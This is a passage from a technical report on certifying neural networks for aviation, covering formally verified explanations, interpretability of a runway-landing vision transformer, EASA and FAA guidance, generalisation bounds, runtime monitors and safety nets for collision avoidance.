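The difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many ReLUs could switch on or off within the input region, so parameter counts are a poor guide to it. The competition's entrants also simplify their networks to make proofs feasible. The competition's object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have about a hundredth as many pixels as the landing aid's images.

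Collins Aerospace supplied its networks to give solver developers a realistic aviation problem. An engineer could write some of the properties as requirements, such as that the estimated life must stay within a given range whenever certain sensor readings are within theirs. The company also worked with EASA on ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for machine learning. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, ForMuLA proposes checking coverage by dividing the operational design domain into small regions and confirming that each contains enough examples. They object that the report doesn't specify how small the regions should be, and that its case study used only combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, judged by eye.

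### Explanations with a guarantee

An abductive explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the output as long as they stay fixed, whatever the other features do within stated bounds. It must also contain nothing superfluous, so removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. For an input $x$, a network $f$ and a set of fixed features $X$, the guarantee is

$$\forall x':\ \Big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in X,\ \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for } i \notin X\Big) \Rightarrow |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

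Here $\epsilon$ limits how far each free feature may move, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change in the output. For a classifier, the output condition is that the class stays the same.

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features $Y$ that can break the guarantee when only they are free:

$$\exists x':\ x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin Y,\ \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for } i \in Y,\ \ |f(x') - f(x)| > \delta$$

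"Smallest" here means only that no feature can be dropped. Another explanation of the same output may contain fewer features, but finding the shortest one usually takes too much computation.

Suppose a toy network calculates how many pixels the landing aid's estimated corner moves when the brightness of the painted threshold ($t$), the access road ($r$) and the grass ($g$) changes:

$$f = 3\,\text{ReLU}(t) + \text{ReLU}(2r + 2g - 1)$$

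All three changes are zero in the original photograph, so the corner has not moved. Each can vary between −1 and 1, and the engineers accept a movement of up to 2 pixels.

| Free to vary | Largest movement | Within 2 pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | Yes |
| Grass | 1 | Yes |
| Threshold | 3 | No |
| Road and grass | 3 | No |
| Threshold and road | 4 | No |
| Threshold and grass | 4 | No |
| All three | 6 | No |

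The road can vary without changing the prediction if the threshold and grass stay fixed, so {threshold, grass} is an abductive explanation. By the same reasoning, so is {threshold, road}. The contrastive explanations are {threshold} and {road, grass}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, all the features in the contrastive explanation could vary and change the prediction while those in the abductive explanation stayed fixed.

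Changes to the road and grass together can move the corner by 3 pixels, but a certifier who saw only {threshold, grass} might conclude that the road is harmless. To show that the road never matters within these bounds, the maker would have to show that it appears in none of the abductive explanations, and a real image may have an enormous number of them. An engineer who already suspects the road can skip the explanation and use the solver to find how far changes to the road alone can move the corner.

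In Marques-Silva and Huang's four-input example, the first input is irrelevant but has the highest Shapley score. The only abductive explanation consists of the other three inputs, so it avoids this misleading ranking.

### VeriX and the taxiing camera

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes abductive explanations for image networks one pixel at a time, starting with the pixels that seem to affect the output least. A solver checks whether each pixel can vary, along with all the pixels already freed, without changing the output. If it can, it is freed too. If not, it goes into the explanation, and the solver's counterexample shows how changing it can alter the output.

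The order affects the result. In the toy network, starting with the road gives {threshold, grass}, while starting with the grass gives {threshold, road}.

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, software reduces the picture to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant painted line. They also included a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of some images, which the researchers attribute to the network checking that no centreline is there.

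An explanation took about 115 seconds for a small network, 387 seconds for a larger one and 8,815 seconds (almost two and a half hours) for a convolutional network, the type normally used for images. The team reports average explanation sizes only for its other tests, which used different networks, where explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits and 357 of 1,024 for traffic signs.

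The team also compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that picks out image segments meant to be almost enough to determine the model's answer. Only 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations from Anchors withstood 1,000 attempts to change the answer by replacing the rest of the picture with other images. This comparison favours VeriX, because its own guarantee for traffic signs covered brightness changes of only 0.5%.

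### Faster proofs and weaker guarantees

Later methods save time by testing pixels in batches. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut the average time on one digit network from 439 seconds to 42. On another digit network, they found that explanations averaged 399 pixels when the network was wrong and 177 when it was right. Explanation size could therefore serve as a warning sign, but a calculation that takes about half a minute is too slow for a runtime monitor on a landing aid.

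*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. It justifies this by adding up an upper limit on each pixel's effect. Testing pixels separately would not be enough, since two pixels that are harmless alone can be harmful together, like the road and grass. For one traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for the 2024 method. The limits are cautious, so an explanation may include pixels that an exact solver could have freed.

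The largest network in De Palma and Urban (2025), *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, has about 230,000 ReLUs. A standard explanation took about four hours for a digit and seven for a small colour photograph. The digit explanations averaged 452 of 784 pixels. The solver found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was included because the solver ran out of time, not because the pixel had been shown to matter.

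De Palma and Urban therefore separate the pixels that can change the answer from those the solver could not resolve. With this change, the digit explanations took about 74 minutes on average and contained 207 pixels of the first kind and 249 of the second. These averages cover only three images, but the distinction is useful at any scale because it stops a manufacturer from reporting that a pixel can change the answer when the solver only timed out.

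A probabilistic guarantee takes much less computation. Engineers can hold the chosen features fixed, vary the others at random and claim that the output stays within its limit in all but a small fraction of cases. By the rule used earlier for heat maps, 2,995 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that this fraction is below one in a thousand, and a computer can do those runs quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one competing tool, NNV, already offers probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for its exact methods.

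Levy and Perl describe a comparison of RoMA, a statistical method, with exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks. RoMA estimates how often random changes to an input cause an error. Its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. The comparison tested robustness, not explanations, and RoMA assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, which isn't always true. If "1%" means one percentage point, the estimates are also far too imprecise to show that a failure rate is as low as one in ten million.

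### Would a proof satisfy a certifier?

A formal explanation has exact fidelity within its bounds if the solver is correct. Finding one can take a solver call for every pixel, but a second team with a different solver can confirm the guarantee with one call. The maker may therefore not have to qualify the tool that found the explanation. Reproducing the same explanation is harder because the team needs the same pixel order, and a time limit can make the result depend on the computer's speed.

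Solvers can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, and one of its tests contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that "prove" false claims. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. Using the assistant wouldn't rule the tool out at TQL-5, but its user would need strong tests of its proofs.

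Rounding is another problem. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline cases can therefore come out differently on different software. For an aircraft, the proof would have to cover the converted network and account for how the onboard hardware rounds.

The bounds are a more serious weakness. Uniform haze of density $h$ mixes each pixel's brightness $x_i$ with the brightness $a$ of the haze:

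$$x'_i = (1-h)\,x_i + h\,a$$

Haze with $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.9$ raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase of 0.24 is nearly five times the 5% change allowed in the taxiing explanations, so the proof doesn't cover it, even though the 5% limit includes many speckled patterns that no camera would record.

Engineers could put the haze formula in front of the network as an extra layer and have the solver check every density from 0 to 0.3. The proof would be only as realistic as the formula, which doesn't account for real haze thickening with distance. Two of the competition's tests similarly use a second network to generate the disturbed images. In one, a taxiing network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and neither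 test includes haze.

Describing disturbances this way could also make explanations readable. An engineer can use a statement like "The corner stays within two pixels if the sun angle is fixed, whatever the haze", but not a list of 452 pixels. Wu, Li and colleagues left for future work the question of whether people find pixel explanations useful.

Even a realistic proof about one photograph covers only that photograph and its near variants. As the aircraft approaches, the runway's edges move across the image and change some pixels by far more than 5%, so a later frame needs its own proof. At the taxiing convolutional network's rate of about six seconds per pixel, one explanation for a landing-aid image would take 18 days. Faster methods would reduce that time, but the landing aid's network is probably larger, which would add to it. Even faithful proofs for a random sample of photographs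 would have the same sampling limits as heat maps.

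## Can evidence come from inside a neural network?

A solver can prove that a network's output stays within a limit, but the proof doesn't show what the network has learned to detect. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find this out by studying the network's internal features and computations. This could be useful to a certifier because a network may use the same internal feature on every landing approach, so a finding about that feature could apply to far more than one photograph.

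In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford University applied this approach to a landing network. They describe the result as the first concrete piece of the internal evidence that EASA's guidance requires.

### The network and its images

The network is a vision transformer, which represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers (a vector) and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. The team started with DINOv2-S, which other researchers had trained on general images, and trained it further on runway images. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces 256 patch vectors of 384 numbers each. A final layer uses these vectors to calculate the corners as weighted averages of patch positions.

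This final layer has only about 1,500 weights. The team kept it small so that the network would have to find the runway before this layer, which makes the patch vectors the natural place to look for what the network has learned. The team also avoided a convolutional network because its vectors each blend information from a wider area of the image and are therefore harder to interpret.

The images come from LARDv2, the dataset that *LARD 2.0* describes. It has about 110,000 synthetic images of approaches to major airports, taken between 6 kilometres and 280 metres from the runway threshold. Its developers rendered the same aircraft positions with five image sources, so the same approach can appear in several visual styles. They split the airports equally between the training and test sets. The Stanford team used four of the sources: the flight simulator X-Plane and satellite imagery from Google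 Earth, ArcGIS and Bing Maps.

The team simplified the task in two ways. It cropped every image so that the runway was in view, assuming a separate system would find the runway first. Many airports have parallel runways, so the team also painted a small coloured square in the corner of the image to indicate which one the network should locate.

The median error on the test images was 1.91 pixels, which Valentin and colleagues consider typically good enough for calculating the aircraft's position. But nearly half the images probably had errors above two pixels, large enough to matter at long range. The mean error was 4.39 pixels because the network did much worse on some images, such as those where something hid part of the runway.

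### Splitting the vectors into features

None of the 384 numbers in a patch vector is likely to mean anything by itself. The team assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all 384 numbers, and that only a few concepts are present in any patch. A patch vector $z$ is then a sum of directions $d_j$, each multiplied by an amount $x_j$ that is usually zero:

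$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512} d_{512}$$

The directions are called features. To find them, the team used K-SVD, an algorithm from signal processing. If the columns of $Z$ are patch vectors, the columns of $D$ are the features and the columns of $X$ are the amounts, K-SVD looks for

$$\min_{D,X} \lVert Z - DX \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most 8 non-zero amounts per patch}$$

It alternates between finding the best amounts for the current features and adjusting the features to reduce the remaining error.

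Vectors of two numbers can illustrate the first step. Suppose the features are "threshold" (1, 0), "runway edge" (0.6, 0.8) and "haze" (0, 1), and a patch has the vector (2.6, 0.8). The algorithm measures how well each feature matches the patch by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. This gives 2.6 for threshold, 2.2 for runway edge and 0.8 for haze. The algorithm picks threshold and subtracts 2.6 times that feature, which leaves (0, 0.8). Haze is now the best match, and subtracting 0.8 times haze leaves (0, 0). The algorithm therefore describes the patch as 2.6 parts threshold and 0.8 parts haze.

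K-SVD produces unnamed features. People have to work out what each one represents, such as "threshold", by looking at the patches where it is strongest.

The team fitted 512 features to about 237,000 vectors from the test images, mostly from the patches that most influenced the estimated corners. Eight features per patch reproduced more than 90% of the variation in these vectors. The part they missed could still be important, because an error with 10% of the variation can be about 32% as long as the original vector ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). A more useful check would be to feed the reconstructed vectors to the final layer and measure how far the corners move.

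### Labelling features as content or style

Valentin and colleagues argue that a network must at least distinguish content from style before anyone can assure it. Content is what the task depends on, such as runway edges and threshold markings. Style is incidental detail, such as colour grading or how a simulator draws grass.

They label features by comparing the four image sources. Let $p_j^s$ be the share of patches from source $s$ in which feature $j$ is active. The coefficient of variation measures how much this share differs between sources:

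$$CV_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ over the four sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ over the four sources}}$$

A feature counts as content if its value is below the median for all features, and as style if it is above. The made-up figures below show how this works.

| Feature | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.07 |
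| Access road | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.07 |
| Tree line | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| Simulator's grass | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.16 |

The team chose the median because it needs no tuning, but a median split labels half of the features as content even in a network that has learned almost nothing useful. Whether the tree line counts as content depends on the other features, not on whether trees help to locate a runway. The labels alone therefore cannot show that a network separates content from style.

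The access road is a more serious problem. Comparing image sources can separate a scene from the way it was drawn, but a real road beside the threshold is part of the scene. If all four sources show the road, the method will count a feature that responds to it as content, and could therefore accept the shortcut that certifiers worry about.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also mislabel features that respond to something incidental that all four sources share, such as clear skies. LARDv2 has this limitation. Some of its sources can't simulate bad weather or night, so its developers used only optimal weather to allow comparison between sources. They note that the flight simulators could produce images of bad weather and night, so a maker could add haze and low sun and repeat the test.

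The team also looked at the patches that most strongly activated some features. Content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while style features responded to rendering artefacts and ground textures. This is encouraging, but the published examples cover only eight of the 512 features, and the team calls the selection "slightly curated". The horizon is also questionable as content, because it can show the aircraft's tilt but not where a runway's corners are.

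### Measuring what the output relies on

The next step is to measure how much the final layer relies on each feature. If $W$ contains the final layer's weights for the four corners, the score is

$$\text{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \times \text{average of } |x_j| \text{ over all patches}$$

The first factor measures how strongly the final layer responds to the feature. The second is large if the feature is often active or has high values. Content features received 82% of the total score and style features 18%.

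The team also trained a second version of the network from scratch, without the general images. The two versions did almost equally well on the training images, but the second was much worse on the test images.

| | Started from general images | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error, test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error, test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
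| Share of score on content | 82% | 80% |

The two networks differ in how well they generalise, which a measure of reliance on content should help to predict. But their scores on this measure are statistically indistinguishable, because each varied by about five percentage points between training runs. Valentin and colleagues suggest that reliance on content explains why both networks do well on the test set, but accept that it can't explain the gap between them. A certifier couldn't tell from the two scores alone which network was better.

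The 82% is also less impressive than it seems, because a final layer with no preference for content could score about as high. Suppose every content feature is active in 4% of patches from each of the four sources, while every style feature is active in 4% of patches from just one. Averaged over the four sources, a style feature is active in only 1% of patches. If the final layer responds equally to all 512 features and they are equally strong when active, content gets $4/(4+1) = 80\%$ of the score. Real features won't fit this pattern exactly, but 50% is clearly the wrong baseline for the 82%. A fairer comparison would recalculate the share with random weights in the final layer.

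The reliance score can also count features that have no effect on the output. The final layer compares patches with one another, so adding the same amount to every patch's score doesn't change the output. If one patch scores 5 and another scores 1, the first gets 98% of the weight. If a haze feature adds 3 to both scores, the first still gets 98%. The haze feature would have a high reliance score even though it didn't move the corner.

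Engineers could measure the effect directly by removing a feature from every patch and running the final layer again:

$$z'_p = z_p - x_{jp}\, d_j$$

If the corners move by ten pixels when engineers remove the "simulator's grass" feature, the network relies on it. Valentin and colleagues leave this test, called ablation, for future work. It would need little computation and would measure the effect in pixels, which a maker could compare with a safety requirement. The test would cover only the final layer, so engineers would also have to find out what makes the earlier layers activate a feature. A "threshold" feature, for example, might respond partly to the access road.

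### Rejecting images that lack the right features

Valentin and colleagues also built a runtime monitor that checks for runway features inside the network. They call an image "out of model scope" if the network has not found enough of the features it needs, even if the image falls within the operational design domain and the output looks normal. The monitor is meant to complement others that check a system's inputs and outputs.

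The monitor first averages the patch vectors, giving more weight to the patches that determine the corners, and splits the result into features. Let $a_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is not. The monitor then calculates the probability that the image is usable:

$$P(\text{usable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

Because $b$ can't be positive, the monitor is not biased towards accepting an image in which it finds no features. Each feature it finds can only raise the probability. Suppose $b$ is −3, the threshold feature adds 2.5, and the left and right edges add 1.5 each. The probability is 5% with no features, 50% with both edges, and 92% with both edges and the threshold. During training, a penalty on the sum of the weights sets most of them to zero, so an engineer has fewer features to review.

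One version of the monitor used 34 of the 512 features. It gave a randomly chosen usable image a higher probability than a randomly chosen unusable one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 78% of the selected features were labelled as content.

A maker cannot work out error rates from a score of 0.96 alone, because they also depend on where the maker sets the limit for rejection. If the monitor's scores for usable and unusable images followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that let through 5% of unusable images would reject about 20% of usable ones, and a limit that let through 1% would reject about 44%. The real curves may differ, so a maker would have to measure both error rates at its chosen limit.

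The test was also easy. The unusable images were crops from the same photographs that left out all four runway corners, so the monitor mainly had to recognise whether a runway was there. Valentin and colleagues want it to catch a harder case, in which the runway is in view but the network fails to recognise it. Images with worn paint or a snow-covered threshold would test this better, as would images of taxiways, whose tarmac edges and painted lines could activate many of the same features. Since no feature can lower the probability, a sign that the strip is a taxiway could not count against it.

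The team trained the monitor on 70% of these crops and tested it on the rest, but they had already fitted the 512 features to the test images. A maker would need to fit the features to other images, because EASA expects test data to be independent of development data.

Despite these limits, the monitor can show which features are missing, unlike a monitor that only measures how unusual an image is. The 34 yes-or-no values would fit in five bytes per image, so an aircraft could easily record them. Investigators could then see, for example, that the network had stopped detecting the threshold four seconds before an error, even if nobody had kept the images.

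### Does EASA ask for evidence about internal features?

According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance sets three targets for runtime monitoring: a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal "situation representation". They base the third target on objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05, and they treat the network's patch vectors as its situation representation.

EASA's text does not support this reading. Under HF-01, a system should be able to "build its own individual situation representation". EASA uses this term for the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness, meaning information about the surroundings, the system and the user that is processed so that the system can project what will happen next. EASA's suggested means of compliance concern access to the right data for long enough and enough computing power to process it. EASA does not mention a network's internal features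 there or ask the maker to monitor them.

HF-03 is about a person and a system sharing an understanding of the situation, and HF-05 is about recognising a poor strategy and arguing for a better one. EASA wrote both, along with HF-01, for Level 2B, where a system such as a virtual co-pilot collaborates with the crew, but it places its own example of a visual landing aid at Level 1A. A network that finds four corners in one image holds no information about the pilot and predicts nothing about the next few seconds, so it would not meet HF-01 however readable its features were.

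EXP-02 and EXP-03, which cover explanations for engineers and certifiers, are a better fit. One of EASA's example methods, finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, resembles how the Stanford team inspected its features. In a separate objective, LM-02, EASA asks the maker to record the explainability capabilities of the model it selects. The maker could use that record to justify choosing a transformer on the grounds that its patch vectors are easier to study.

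The Stanford work could therefore help a maker meet EASA's objectives, but it does not fill a gap that EASA has identified in HF-01 or HF-03. These objectives come from the 2024 issue of the concept paper. EASA has since proposed Issue 03, so a maker starting a project now would also need to check the newer wording.

### How complete and stable are the features?

Valentin and colleagues say that a full account of a deep network is still out of reach, and instead propose conditions that a trustworthy network should at least meet. The wider field is similarly cautious. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

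Their survey covers several known problems with sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that do a similar job to K-SVD. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A feature can split, so that "threshold" becomes "threshold from the left" and "worn threshold". One feature can also absorb part of another. For example, "runway edge" might stop activating near the threshold because a more specific "runway corner" feature activates instead. If K-SVD has the same problem, a monitor that expects "runway edge" could reject a good image.

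Features can also change when researchers repeat the analysis from a different random starting point. This can change the evidence about what the network relies on, even though the network and its output stay the same. In the two-number example, the algorithm described the patch (2.6, 0.8) as 2.6 parts threshold and 0.8 parts haze, but 2 parts threshold and 1 part runway edge give the same vector. If the final layer simply adds the two numbers, the patch scores 3.4 either way. In the first description, threshold contributes 2.6 of the 3.4, so content accounts for 76% of the score. In the second, content accounts for the whole score, because threshold and runway edge are both content.

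The Stanford team repeated its experiments five times and got similar overall figures, with an average of 34 features in the monitor, give or take six. The same features may not have appeared each time, and the team lists stability across training runs as future work. EASA approves one fixed network, so a maker would mainly need to show that repeating the analysis on that network leads to the same conclusions.

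Researchers can instead study single neurons, the basic units of a network. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected individual neurons by hand in recurrent networks, which process text in sequence. Some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Neurons would be more convenient as evidence because they are part of the network itself. Two teams examining the same network would read the same values from the same neurons, without having to agree on a set of features first. But a few readable neurons don't explain a whole network. Valentin and colleagues looked for directions because earlier research had found that single numbers inside large transformers do not each correspond to one concept. Engineers would still have to test the meaning they assign to each neuron, because one that seems to detect a runway's threshold stripes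 might respond just as strongly to a pedestrian crossing.

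## Can a system be approved without explaining its model?

Some makers would rather not depend on explanations at all. Daedalean, which built the landing aid, said in a short video, *Explainable AI: Beware What You Wish For* (2022), that explainable AI could not make DO-178C work for neural networks. It wanted makers to demonstrate that a network generalises and to quantify "domain gaps", the differences between test conditions and those in service.

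According to Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, in AOPA's article *Daedalean PilotEye*, the underlying reason is that nobody can trace how each of a network's millions of parameters affects the output. A heat map doesn't make this possible, even if it correctly shows what influenced a corner estimate.

Daedalean is not neutral, since it sells neural networks and developed the W-shaped process with EASA. It also supplied a feature attribution analysis with its landing aid, so it evidently finds explanations useful for spotting faults, but it objects to using them in place of traceability.

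The FAA seems to be moving in a similar direction. In September 2025, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, reported that the FAA was worried about the draft industry standard's emphasis on development processes. It wanted more evaluation of the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics that makers should turn into requirements:

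- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error
- the confidence that each output deserves
- how much the output changes when the input changes
- how completely the data covers the valid inputs

Engineers can measure all of these without knowing how the model works. But by the same account, the FAA's roadmap implies that makers must still show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them.

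An industry representative quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says that engineers already verify features by their behaviour and effect on safety, however they are implemented. That is only partly true of aviation software, since DO-178C also calls for code reviews and test coverage of the code. A manufacturer that goes without those checks needs much stronger evidence of how the system behaves.

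### How much a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's true error rate can be from the measured one. The simplest bound applies to a finished network that engineers test on $n$ new, independent images. With an accepted chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the margin is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 images and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, regardless of the network's size. If the network misplaced a corner in 1% of those images, its true error rate is below about 2.4%, with 95% confidence.

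The formula no longer holds if engineers compare several networks on the same images and keep the best, because the winner may just have been lucky. For $M$ networks, the bound has to cover all of them at once:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Training is a choice of this kind, because it selects one set of weights from all possible sets. If each of the $W$ weights is stored in 32 bits, there are $M = 2^{32W}$ possible networks, and $\ln M$ is about $22W$.

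| Case | Images | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One finished network, new images | 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| Best of 20 networks, compared on the same images | 10,000 | 1.8 percentage points |
| Network with 13,000 weights, its own training images | 1 million | 38 percentage points |
| Network with 20 million weights, its own training images | 1 million | About 1,490 percentage points |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the last margin places no limit on it. Even for a network as small as those for ACAS Xu, a million training examples leave a margin of 38 percentage points. More refined bounds are tighter, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA acknowledges that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

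EASA nevertheless asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in objective LM-04. Its Proposed Issue 03 splits this into two objectives, one for a bound established in advance and one for a bound established afterwards. Testing on new images looks like a practical way to meet the second objective, but the first remains difficult for any large network.

As with heat maps, though, frames from the same approach are not independent. If the 10,000 test images come from only 100 approaches, the margin could widen from 1.4 points to almost 14. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images.

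The bound also says nothing about domain gaps. Suppose the network errs on 1% of dry runways, all the test images show dry runways, and 5% of the images in service show wet ones. If the network fails on every wet runway, its error rate in service is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.95\%$$

This is almost six times the measured rate, and testing on more dry images would not reveal it. A measured bound is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the tests resemble conditions in service.

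### Covering the operating conditions

To make that argument, a maker can divide each parameter of the operational design domain into ranges and count the images in each combination of ranges. Ten parameters with five ranges each give $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. LARDv2's roughly 110,000 runway images could cover at most 1.1% of them. Some combinations are impossible, such as bright sunlight at night, but removing those rarely leaves a manageable number.

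Engineers can choose to cover only every pair of ranges, so that each range of haze appears with each range of distance, and likewise for every other pair of parameters. A few dozen carefully chosen images can do this for all ten parameters. But some errors occur only when three conditions coincide. In the earlier worked example, the predicted error was 8 pixels when haze, low sun and long distance occurred together, but no more than 4 pixels with any two of them. A set of images can include every pair of these conditions without including all three in the same image.

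Werner and colleagues point out that EASA doesn't specify tools or processes, which leaves the choice of method to the maker. They propose that the maker first describe how people will use the system, then the conditions it will operate in and the functions it must perform, and finally derive the model's operational design domain from these.

Counting alone cannot identify the access road as a problem, because objects beside the runway are not counted until somebody adds them as a parameter. Explanations can help engineers identify such problems without becoming part of the safety case. If a heat map leads engineers to suspect the road, they can add "objects near the threshold" to the operational design domain, collect images with and without such objects, and measure the difference. The safety case can then cite the measurements.

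### What monitors catch and miss

Makers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and try to catch its errors in flight. Suppose the landing network misplaces a corner in 100 of 10,000 images, and a runtime monitor flags 90% of the bad estimates but also 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong corner | 90 | 10 |
| Right corner | 495 | 9,405 |

Wrong estimates that reach the pilot fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but the system also withholds almost 6% of its estimates, about five in six of which were right. A maker can measure both rates without explaining the network. However, the 90% reduction in wrong estimates applies to the kinds of error in the test, and the monitor may miss new kinds.

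Some errors are hard for a particular monitor to catch. If the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same few pixels, they still fit a runway of the recorded size. An output monitor would accept them, and the geometry software would calculate a plausible but wrong position. An input monitor would not flag the error either, because nothing about the photograph is unusual.

A monitor that compared the network's position with satellite navigation could expose this error, since the two positions would disagree. But a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean assessed the landing system as a backup for other navigation systems, and a backup has to work when satellite navigation has failed. The monitor would then have no position to compare against while the pilot was depending on the network.

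*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitors and restrictions on the design each met only some of the objectives.

### Storing every error in advance

For some networks, a maker needs neither a statistical bound nor an explanation, because engineers can check every input the network will ever receive. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, describes how this works for collision avoidance.

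ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, is meant to replace TCAS II, the collision-avoidance equipment now on airliners. Its designers calculate in advance a score for each possible advisory, such as "climb" or "turn left", in each situation, and store the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the highest score. Even after being reduced, the table needs at least 4 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, while the latest versions of one GE flight management computer have 512 megabytes. Neural networks that approximate the table can be far smaller, but they make mistakes, and a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the other one.

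A safety net stores those mistakes alongside the network:

1. Engineers train the network on the whole table.
2. They run the trained network on every situation in the table and compare the advisories.
3. Wherever the two disagree, they save the situation and the correct advisory in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the original table. If the small table contains it, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

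The researchers built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of ACAS X that give horizontal and vertical advisories.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
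| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These percentages work out to roughly 7,500 stored corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce total storage for VCAS to about 20 MiB. Producing an advisory took less than 50 microseconds on average on an ordinary workstation processor, while the real system updates about once a second.

The network is meant to memorise the table, so the same table can serve for training and testing. Engineers normally try to prevent memorisation and keep separate data for testing. The table contains no unseen situations, so the gap that makers must bound under LM-04 is zero. A poor network would be just as safe as a good one, but would need more stored corrections. An explanation of the network would add nothing to this argument, because every advisory has already been checked against the right answer.

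However, the guarantee covers only the situations in the table, and aircraft are usually between them. HCAS has 41 bearings from −180 to 180 degrees, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding to the nearest bearing can therefore misplace an aircraft 20,000 feet away by almost 1,600 feet. The original systems avoid this rounding by interpolating between neighbouring entries. A 2021 safety net used solvers to check continuous regions instead of single points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

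HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. It fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 for a single HCAS network. They warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified product. A safety net also reproduces any mistake in the original table.

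Safety nets work when a network compresses a function that engineers already know. This method can't help the landing aid because nobody has a table that gives the right corners for every possible photograph. If one existed, the network wouldn't need to learn the task from examples.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to both black-box models and post-hoc explanations of them. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, which makes it hard to trust either.

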